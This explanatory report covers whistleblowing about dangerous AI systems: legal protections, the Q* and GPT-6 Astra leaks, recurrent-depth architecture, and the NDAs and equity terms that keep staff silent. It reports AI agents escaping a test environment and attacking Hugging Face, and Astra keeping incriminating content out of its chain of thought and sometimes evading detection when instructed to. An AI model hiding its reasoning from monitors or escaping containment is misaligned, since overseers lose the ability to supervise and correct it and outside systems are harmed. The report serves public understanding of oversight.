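# Whistleblowing about dangerous AI systems: channels, legal protection and the credibility of unverified warnings

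## What is whistleblowing about a dangerous AI system, and how does it differ from reporting a crime?

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Examples include a nurse who tells a hospital board about unsafe dosing and an accountant who takes false books to a regulator. In AI, potential whistleblowers mostly work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They learn what a new model can do, and how the company built it, before the public or any government does. Several have gone public with warnings since 2024. California now has a law that protects some of them, and bills in Congress would protect more.

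Common definitions of whistleblowing do not require a crime. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)7* (2014), which advises European states on their whistleblower laws, covers anyone who reports "a threat or harm to the public interest" in the context of their work, in a public body or a private firm. *What is a Whistleblower?*, from the American non-profit Government Accountability Project, bases its definition on what the person "reasonably believes" the information shows, and includes concerns based on the public interest as well as on the law. Reasonable belief is also the usual legal test. The belief must be sincere and reasonable given the facts the person knows, but it need not prove correct.

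The law protects far fewer reports than the word "whistleblowing" covers. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion, if its content, its recipient and the reporter's belief meet set conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found that existing protections tend to apply when the whistleblower reports on an accepted topic and follows the established procedure. Someone who reports a real danger to the wrong office can therefore be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense and still have no protection.

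### Leaks, letters, resignations and bug reports

People who worry about AI have also leaked documents and information, signed letters, resigned publicly and filed bug reports. These actions can overlap with whistleblowing, but they don't always.

A leak is an unauthorised release of confidential information, usually made anonymously to a journalist. At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model improved its performance but left less of its reasoning visible. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the source was an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. VOA, the American public broadcaster, drew on help from the Government Accountability Project to distinguish leakers from whistleblowers among US government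 workers. It describes a leaker as someone who breaks a federal statute, gives classified material to the media, or passes on political gossip that isn't evidence of wrongdoing. This distinction is hard to apply to a private company, because a model's design is confidential but not classified, and readers can seldom tell whether an anonymous source meant to warn anyone.

An open letter is public but doesn't have to reveal any secrets. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let their staff speak about risks.

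Someone who resigns publicly explains why they left but may not disclose what they saw. William Saunders (2024) testified to the US Senate that he quit OpenAI because he lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at almost all cognitive tasks). His resignation alone was a protest, but his testimony comes closer to whistleblowing because senators can act on what they hear.

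Security bug reports work differently because the recipient wants them and often pays for them. In October 2026, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #190*, a group used ChatGPT to build an attack that broke completely through the defences of Google's Chrome browser, and claimed a $250,000 bounty. The group needed no inside knowledge, and Google had good reason to fix the flaw. Companies are usually less receptive to a researcher who objects to the design of an AI model, because if they chose the design on purpose, they don't consider it a flaw.

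### Who holds the knowledge

Employees have "unique visibility" into the risks of new AI systems, according to the Harvard law student Ben Gantt, though a large company will not show every project to every employee. Contractors may do the same work, but their different kind of contract can leave them without legal protection. Gantt notes that California's new law, for example, does not cover them.

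Outside evaluators are organisations that a developer invites to examine a model or an incident, and they see what the developer agrees to show them. One of them, the research organisation METR, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how long such evaluators had access, who paid them and whether a contract limits what they may disclose, because without these details an evaluation can look like a safety certificate.

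Independent researchers, who have no such invitation, can test a model only once the public can use it, and even then they take some risk. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw may therefore be banned from the platform or sued. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting a legal safe harbour for this work.

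Outsiders learn most of what they know about a developer's practices from what the developer chooses to publish. The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 large developers, which averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about the measures taken against them. Those figures are two years old and the companies have published a good deal since, but they still mostly decide what to publish.

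Regulators can demand more information, but they may not get it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered his subpoenas about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested these claims. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with Bonta's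 office.

The US federal government has no general right to examine a model before release. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that participation is voluntary. A November 2026 bill would make reviews mandatory. Until such a law passes, federal officials may first hear of a dangerous design from an employee, or may never hear of it.

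### A danger that no law forbids

In 2024 Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee, accused the company of breaking US copyright law when it built ChatGPT. A court can decide whether the company's conduct breached that law. An employee who fears that a new model could escape its developer's control is instead making a forecast about a technology on which experts disagree, and there may be no statute to judge the facts against.

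Most whistleblower law is designed for cases like Balaji's. According to two whistleblower lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), state laws against retaliation may protect a worker who reports fraud, theft or another violation, but the report has to concern conduct that breaks a law. Bommasani and colleagues give an example that falls outside such laws, in which a company releases a model without following the steps in its own safety policy. The release may clearly create a risk and break the policy without violating any law.

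The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagine an OpenAI employee who saw the danger beforehand, believed it was substantial and specific, and reported it to a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether American law would have protected that employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only those made by government employees. Sayidali and colleagues are campaigning for a broader statute, so they have a reason to stress this gap. Gantt and the two lawyers describe much the same gap, but they also want Congress to act.

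Protecting only workers who report breaches of law leaves out many of the risks that most worry the people who build frontier AI, because until very recently there were few laws specific to it. A test of illegality works best in a heavily regulated industry such as aviation. The case for the test is that a statute gives the worker, the employer and the judge a fixed standard to argue about, whereas "danger" could cover any heated technical disagreement, and companies have a legitimate interest in keeping such disagreements, and the secrets in them, confidential.

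The line between dangerous and unlawful conduct is also less firm than it sounds. Bonta's lawsuit relies partly on California's old law of public nuisance, under which he argues that OpenAI's testing practices endangered the public. If he wins, conduct that looked merely dangerous to an employee in the spring of 2026 will turn out to have been unlawful, but employees have to decide whether to speak before the court rules.

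Legislators have started to distinguish danger from illegality. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no rule. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further, but it was still pending according to Legal 500's article *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (5 November 2026).

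### Evidence that is also a secret

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous may be the company's most valuable property, whereas a photograph of a leaking chemical drum reveals little that a competitor would want. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article about bias in automated decisions, that courts and the public struggle to examine algorithms because companies own them. She points to Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. His disclosures set off several federal inquiries, and he risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements, contracts that forbid sharing an employer's confidential information.

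Disclosing how a dangerous AI system is designed might help others build one, which was not the main worry with Wylie's account. If a technique makes models both more capable and harder to supervise, a description precise enough to convince an expert could also help another company copy it. Such a description is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm.

### Architecture and chain of thought

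A model's architecture is how its parts fit together and how information moves between them. A large language model has many layers, each of which does calculations on a set of numbers and passes the result to the next. In a conventional model, information moves only forwards through the layers. After the last layer, the model outputs a token, which is a word or part of one, then starts again from the first layer with that token added to the text. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* has a fuller account.

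A model cannot solve a hard problem in one pass through its layers, so developers train models to write out intermediate steps and read them back in, much as a student does long division on paper. People and other programs can also read this text, which is called the chain of thought. Hashim recalls that OpenAI said such reading helped it catch a model misbehaving during training. Much of what investigators know about the Hugging Face attack comes from the text that the agents left behind. Researchers have not established that the written steps fully match the model's underlying calculation, and bad training methods could reward a model for writing something misleading. But the other main approach, working out a model's aims from its internal numbers, has so far produced few practical tools for supervision.

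A model's architecture can reduce how much it needs to write. With recurrent depth, the technique in the Astra leak, a model passes its internal numerical state back through its layers before it outputs the next token. According to Understanding AI, a model that runs through its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, and it needs less memory. More of the reasoning then happens in numbers that nobody can readily read. How much more depends on how far a developer takes the technique, and OpenAI maintains that it has not taken it far.

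### The example researcher

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been pressing inside the company to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak believes he was fired for this. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Because the facts are disputed, the case is a poor test of how the law would apply.

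The example researcher is a hypothetical employee of a frontier developer. She learns that a model in training uses a design that makes its reasoning much harder to read. She believes this is dangerous, but she knows of no law the company has broken. She has told nobody yet and is considering five people she could tell: her manager, a state attorney general, a member of Congress, a safety researcher at another organisation, and a journalist.

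## What happened when word of a secret AI design got out?

Anonymous sources have twice set off widespread alarm by telling journalists about an unreleased OpenAI system, first in November 2023 about a project called Q* and then in September 2026 about the design of GPT-6 Astra. Hardly anyone who reacted in public had seen either system. Some of what the sources said has since proved right, and some is still in dispute. Other outlets also introduced errors when they repeated the claims.

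### Q*, November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when the company pushed back "the veil of ignorance", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. The board fired him the next day. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, and he got his job back late on Tuesday 21 November.

By the morning of Thursday 23 November there was a new account of why the board had acted. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters attributed this to two people "familiar with the matter", who described the letter as one item in a longer list of the board's grievances, which included a worry that OpenAI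 was selling advances before it understood their consequences.

"Familiar with the matter" could mean that the two people had written the letter, read it or only heard about it from a colleague. If both had heard about it from the same colleague, they would count for little more than one source. Reuters could not get a copy of the letter. It seems to have known who wrote it, because it asked them for comment, but they did not respond. The sources did not specify which dangers the letter described.

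Reuters relied on one person, who was not authorised to speak for OpenAI, for its description of the system's abilities. The person said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain maths problems at the level of grade-school pupils, and that this success had made researchers very optimistic about what it would do later. Some people at OpenAI thought Q* might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. Reuters could not verify any of these claims.

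The system's ability to do school arithmetic caused excitement because language models in 2023 worked by predicting likely words and could answer the same question differently each time. A mathematical problem usually has one right answer, so a model that reliably finds it may be doing something closer to reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* adds that the problems were not in the system's training data, which would rule out simple memorisation.

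OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters, but one of the two sources said that the company had then acknowledged both Q* and the letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had sent the message to alert employees to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. Both descriptions could be true, since she could have mentioned the project and the letter without confirming either.

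The Verge, a technology news site, then reported a denial from a person familiar with the matter, who was also anonymous. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*, this person said that the board never received such a letter and that OpenAI's research progress was not the reason for the firing. Researchers may have written a letter that never reached the board, but then Reuters' sources were probably wrong that it contributed to Altman's firing.

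There is better evidence for the project than for the letter. According to The Decoder's summary, a separate story on Q* in The Information did not report on the letter, but it named two researchers behind the system, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had built on work by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. A demonstration had reportedly been circulating inside the company for several weeks.

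#### Errors in the retelling

The claims changed as outlets repeated them. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, writes that Murati acknowledged a letter sent "by the board", but Reuters' source had described a letter to the board. IBTimes UK reported that Murati told staff a letter about Q* led to Altman's dismissal, although Reuters reported no such statement from her. Pakistan's Express Tribune reprinted the Reuters text under a subheading that put the warning after the firing. Someone who read only the IBTimes version would have thought an OpenAI executive had confirmed the most dramatic part of the story.

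People also looked for earlier hints. The Decoder suggests that Altman's summit remark may refer to the same event as a mid-September post by an anonymous account, Jimmy Apples, claiming that "AGI has been achieved internally". The dates don't match well, since Altman was describing something from the previous couple of weeks. He had also repeated the Jimmy Apples phrase on Reddit, then edited his message to say that he was only joining in with a meme.

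Outside researchers mostly guessed what Q* was from its name. The Q might stand for Q-learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for correct actions, and the asterisk might refer to A*, a 1968 method for finding a route through a network. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute thought Q* probably had to do with high-school mathematics, and pointed to work on mathematical reasoning that OpenAI had published that year. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, said there was no evidence that OpenAI's technology was on a path to artificial general intelligence, and that its researchers were unlikely to have had ideas that nobody else had. IBTimes UK, which collected these views, concluded that it was "safe to assume" that Q* could not destroy humanity, but a name and a guess at the method were not enough to support that conclusion.

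#### What became known later

Nearly three years later, one of the two named researchers, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, published his recollections. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay dated 6 September, Pachocki (2026) writes that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made him confident OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which form their own chains of thought. He and "Szymon" spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves within their lifetimes, and "wondering how to alert people to the significance of this".

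The essay does not mention Q* or a letter to the board, but the two names, the year and the subject match The Information's 2023 story. RLSlow was probably Q* or its direct ancestor, though this is an inference that Pachocki does not confirm.

If the inference is right, Reuters' source had the technical story roughly correct. OpenAI had an early result that was mathematically modest but that insiders considered momentous. Critics who dismissed grade-school math were judging the system by its current performance, while people at OpenAI were judging it by how much the method would improve with more computing power. Reasoning models are now, in Pachocki's words, a rapidly growing part of the economy, but their commercial success doesn't show whether they will threaten humanity.

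One anonymous account of the letter still contradicts another. Pachocki recalls wanting to alert people, which makes it easier to believe that somebody at OpenAI wrote to the board, but he does not say that anyone did.

### How recurrent depth works

The 2026 alarm was about a design that could make it less necessary for models to reason in writing. If RLSlow was Q*, the 2023 alarm was about the method that taught them to reason that way.

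The newsletter Astral Codex Ten explains the design with a toy transformer, the type of network behind most modern AI, that has only four layers. A word goes in at layer 1, passes through layers 2, 3 and 4, and the model outputs its prediction of the next word. That makes four steps of calculation. Suppose a problem needs eight. An ordinary reasoning model does the first four, writes down an intermediate result, reads it back in at layer 1 and does four more. Halfway through, there is some text that a person can check. (A real model has around 100 layers and goes round this cycle for every token, which can mean thousands of times on a hard problem.)

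In the recurrent version, also called a "looped transformer", the output of layer 3 goes back to layer 2 instead of on to layer 4. If the data pass through layers 2 and 3 three times, the order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the model does eight steps before it outputs anything. Halfway through, there is only a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that researchers cannot yet read reliably. Some researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese".

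Besides saving memory, looping can make a model cheaper to run. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that looped models in research studies have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, although those figures do not come from Astra. Hidden reasoning is also harder for a competitor to copy by training a smaller model on the larger one's output. The drawback is that a repeated layer only applies the same knowledge again, while a new layer gives the model room for more. Astral Codex Ten compares looping to giving a mathematician more time with a problem, which often helps, but less than finding a better mathematician.

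The same newsletter gives another example of why this matters for safety. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 layers' worth of calculation to work out a harmful plan. A model with 100 layers has to write something down after each tenth of the work, which gives anyone reading the text a chance to notice. A model that runs its 100 layers ten times before each token could finish the plan without writing any of it, as could an ordinary model with 1,000 layers. The danger therefore depends on how much calculation happens between readable tokens, which researchers call serial depth. Looping increases serial depth without adding layers to the model.

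Looping does not by itself eliminate written reasoning. Kahn writes that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is its final answer, but that describes a model that does all its reasoning in loops. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as extra layers would, and that the model can still write out its steps, though it may need fewer of them.

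Some other designs would hide much more reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong from 2 September 2026, contrasts looped transformers with networks that carry a hidden state from each token to the next throughout an answer. The hidden reasoning in such a network can grow for as long as the answer does, whereas a standard looped transformer restarts its loops with each token, and at some point further loops stop helping.

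### Astra, September 2026

Researchers had been worried about losing readable reasoning for some time before Astra. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), a joint paper by people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, described the chain of thought as a unique but fragile opportunity for safety. It acknowledged that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed even when someone reads the text. Its co-authors included Pachocki and Jasmine Wang, who was then at the UK's AI Security Institute and was later hired and then fired by OpenAI.

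On Tuesday 1 September 2026 The Information published Amir Efrati's story about Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong essay, quotes several passages from it. These show that Efrati was more restrained than many of his readers. He attributed the central claim, about less visible reasoning, to one unnamed person, and wrote that the reduced visibility was not necessarily a significant issue with Astra itself. He reported concern inside OpenAI and across the industry that developers who took the technique further would struggle to guard against rogue AI. He also noted that the 2025 joint paper had cited the research behind a technique much like Astra's.

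The best-known reaction came from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. Hashim reports that Greenblatt thought the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The words "if true" are Hashim's, but they fairly summarise a cautious post. Greenblatt wrote that Astra "is reported to use" such a design and that the details were not public. He inferred from the article that the amount of hidden reasoning was limited, so Astra would still depend partly on written reasoning. He most feared that OpenAI would scale the technique up until a model reasoned almost entirely in numbers.

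Greenblatt had no first-hand knowledge of Astra, but he had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what investigators would lose if they couldn't read agents' reasoning. He wrote that even with the agents' written reasoning, it had been tricky to understand what so many of them had done.

Other people also qualified their warnings. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines, but he hoped the reporting was mistaken. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, wrote "Very bad if true". Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said in a post quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) that he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He was concerned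 that OpenAI could now greatly increase the recurrence.

A researcher who posts as xuan thought people were overreacting. Xuan wrote that looped transformers had been in the research literature for years, and that they let a model do somewhat more between tokens without eliminating the written steps. Xuan said they would be more worried if Astra ran the equivalent of 100 passes before each token. Few of the others who reacted named a number that would change their minds.

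#### OpenAI's reply

Pachocki replied on X about four hours after the story broke. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of calculation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse, for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes.

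Pachocki knows Astra's design firsthand, but he also has an obvious interest in calming people down. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him back to the same post. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited the use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

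Two other employees spoke in stronger terms. Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trained a large model that was "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" would be among the darkest in AI so far, but that "this day is not today". Micah Carroll said it was false that OpenAI was using neuralese models. These statements are hard to reconcile with The Information's report unless by "recurrent" and "neuralese" the two men meant something more extreme than a few loops per token. They probably did, since Pachocki's answer addressed the amount of depth, not whether there was any looping.

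Several critics changed their view that night or soon after. Larsen called the clarification "great news" and said the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. According to Kahn, several experts worried more about that precedent than about Astra itself.

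#### What OpenAI published with the model

OpenAI released Astra on Thursday 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states in its fifth point that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, and it is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and infers from this that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

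The same document reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it writes down less of its reasoning.

OpenAI does not mention recurrent depth in the overview. In the system card, the longer technical document that came with the release, OpenAI calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reported. OpenAI also promised in the system card not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not define the limit.

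### How close did Astra come to what researchers had feared?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, imagines a company giving its models "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027. Astra's reported design is similar in one way, because it passes numbers nobody reads through a loop before producing any text. The scale is very different if Pachocki's figure is right. Astral Codex Ten uses invented numbers to illustrate this, suggesting that if GPT-4 had 120 layers, Astra might have the equivalent of 180. An ordinary model with 180 layers would be about as hard to supervise as Astra, and developers have added layers for years without protest from safety researchers.

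*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reaches a similar view and guesses that Astra goes through three or four loops. The post applies a threshold from the safety researcher Fabien Roger, who would still say that a model relies mainly on text if it never does more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through words. One pass through GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, takes about 400 operations, so it would need 250 loops to reach the threshold. Astra presumably has far fewer.

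Geoffrey Irving thinks limits of this kind are much too generous. He asked specialists in the mathematics of circuits, and reported that they agreed a cap on depth has to be very low to guarantee much, and that one in the hundreds is a "fake bound". If he is right, the comparison with GPT-4 is not very reassuring. But ordinary models already have about 100 layers, so it would then be hard to explain why anyone should worry about Astra in particular.

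Greenblatt accepted Pachocki's figure but asked what it left out. He suggested that OpenAI might have built a model that ran at a low depth for now but that the company could easily run at a higher one. The LessWrong post reproduces his questions about whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at a much greater depth, whether Astra was an unusually large jump in hidden reasoning, and whether the design made it natural to add far more depth next time.

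Research on smaller models is mixed on whether running many loops is worthwhile. The developers of one looped model, Huginn, found that it could make use of 64 loops although they had trained it mostly with fewer. Two later models used only four loops and two, which suggests that large numbers of loops may not be worth the extra computation. The post's author took these findings from an AI system's summary and had not read most of the papers, so they are weak evidence. Commenters who had experimented with Huginn said they could turn its internal state into words after each loop. One of them still considered this much worse than a chain of thought, because it yields separate words rather than connected reasoning.

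OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor, as The Information's source had predicted, but it disputes the cause. Korbak attributed this to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki lists three causes: models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise; they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning; and they have become much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

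Recurrent depth would be expected to have that last effect, but Raschka points out that a larger model without loops could also do more reasoning without writing it out, so an outsider cannot easily separate the two explanations. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too steep for general progress alone, and treats recurrent depth as one of several possible causes. The essay adds that everyone should hope OpenAI is wrong about the cause. A company can stop using a technique, but if monitoring gets worse simply because models get smarter, there may be nothing to remove.

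The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra does mathematics without written reasoning. The essay puts the result at about 30 minutes, measured by how long the problems take a person, compared with the five to nine minutes its author would have expected from Astra's general ability. The institute had little time for testing and warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. Another LessWrong post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, describes an independent test in which Astra did roughly three times as well as any other OpenAI model at long sums without written reasoning. This was one person's experiment, and the post acknowledges that the result doesn't prove anything about Astra's design. The post also objects that Pachocki did not say whether he was counting depth for each token or across a whole answer.

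A standard measure would help with that objection. Redwood Research has proposed one in *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*. It measures how much calculation a model can do between points where information has to pass through natural language. According to Redwood, this separates today's designs, even much larger versions of them, from designs that can carry hidden reasoning through an entire text. "Within a factor of two of GPT-4" is harder to use, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth either.

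The evidence so far suggests that Astra is a small step towards the design that researchers feared, and that it still does much of its reasoning in text. The claim that the step is small rests largely on OpenAI's word. The loss of monitorability is better established, because OpenAI measured it and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

### Who told the journalists?

It is tempting to assume that a worried insider supplied both stories. The published descriptions of the sources do not establish this.

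If researchers did write to OpenAI's board about Q*, they were whistleblowers in the ordinary sense, because they reported a danger to people who could act on it. The researchers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, so Reuters' sources may well have been other people, who were not necessarily whistleblowers. The story came out just after a bitter fight over who should run OpenAI, and it gave a serious reason for a decision the board had just reversed. The account from The Verge's source removed that reason. Either account could have suited someone in the dispute, although no evidence shows that this was why the sources spoke.

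Even less is known about the person who described Astra to The Information. Someone "with knowledge of Astra's development" could be a safety researcher who wanted to stop the technique or someone outside OpenAI whom the company had briefed. The story was also about how well the model performed, so the source could be an engineer who was proud of the technique. If the example researcher went to a journalist and asked for anonymity, readers would have just as little information for judging her motives.

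The table sets out where the two cases stand.

| | Q* (November 2023) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Two anonymous people told Reuters about the letter; one of them described the system's abilities | One anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development told The Information |
| Documents seen | Reuters could not review the letter | The passages quoted by others cite a person, and no internal document |
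| Denial | An anonymous source told The Verge that the board never received a letter; OpenAI said that its message to staff did not comment on the accuracy of the reports | OpenAI staff denied that Astra uses neuralese; Pachocki did not deny that it uses recurrence |
| Later confirmation | Pachocki described a 2023 breakthrough in reasoning that was probably Q*, but mentioned no letter | OpenAI confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor; its staff say that architecture is not the cause |

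## What keeps a researcher from speaking?

Much of the pressure on a researcher to stay silent comes from agreements she signed before she had anything to report. When the example researcher joined her company, she promised to keep its information confidential, and she probably accepted part of her pay in shares she cannot yet sell. She may also have agreed to take any dispute to a private arbitrator. If she speaks anyway, the company can dismiss her and give another reason for it.

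### What the contracts restrict

A broad non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can cover a model's design, its safety test results and colleagues' remarks in meetings. A non-disparagement agreement limits criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts. A researcher who told a journalist only that she considered her employer reckless would reveal no secrets but could still break a non-disparagement agreement.

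NDAs can also deter people from making reports that the law allows. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, spoke to specialists for *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). Most said that sweeping or unclear NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. They explained that an employee may not know that a court would probably not enforce a very broad NDA.

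Sayidali and colleagues cite this as a finding that NDAs silence people. It summarises interviews with six organisations, some of which help whistleblowers, and GAO did not try to count reports that were never made. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, gave the auditors more direct evidence. They said some people had refused to cooperate with the commission, or had told it less, because of an NDA. Some NDAs require the signer to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. People bound by them sometimes alerted the company under investigation before answering the commission, so the company could prepare its answers.

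*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous survey in which one AI employee had not known of any government channel for raising concerns and believed that using one would have breached their confidentiality agreements. The briefing argues for new legislation and quotes only a few selected answers, so it can't show how common this belief is.

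The example researcher could pay a lawyer to tell her what her NDA really forbids, but she would have to pay more if the company sued. Some of the specialists told GAO that the prospect of an expensive legal battle may be enough to keep people quiet, even if they would eventually win.

An arbitration clause matters once the company has punished an employee. She has agreed in advance to bring any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually with no jury and no public record. Colleagues with similar complaints may therefore never hear about hers. Wilson and colleagues describe such isolation at the aircraft maker Boeing, although they do not blame arbitration for it. Several employees had each noticed safety hazards, but because they didn't know about one another, they could not put together a full account of the company's failings.

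### Shares that only the company can turn into money

Employees of AI companies typically earn their shares over several years, and they tend to think of shares that have "vested" as pay they have already received. If the company is on the stock market, employees can sell their vested shares there. At a private company, they usually have to wait for a tender offer, which is a sale that the company organises. The company decides when to hold one and who may take part.

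This gives a private company two ways to put pressure on someone who is leaving. It can threaten to cancel her vested shares, or to let her keep them but exclude her from tender offers, leaving her unable to sell them. Either threat can put far more than a year's salary at risk, because shares make up a substantial part of pay at many leading AI companies. A stock market listing would greatly weaken the second threat, but not the first.

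### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used both threats. The documents that governed its shares gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release, which is a promise not to bring legal claims against the company. Anyone who didn't sign would lose their vested shares, which they already owned. The agreement that OpenAI sent them also banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes.

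The secrecy made silence hard to interpret. When several prominent employees resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, people speculated about a secret and dangerous project because nobody who had left the company was talking, according to a Vox passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. He had joined hoping that the company would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and he left because he thought it had not. He wrote about his refusal on LessWrong, and according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), his statement started the conversations that led to the "Right to Warn" letter.

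Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024, and Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that its exit papers should not have contained the provision, and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Vox published documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handled OpenAI's shares, and they contained the 60-day clause. They also let OpenAI reduce any dismissed employee's shares to zero and choose who could join a tender offer.

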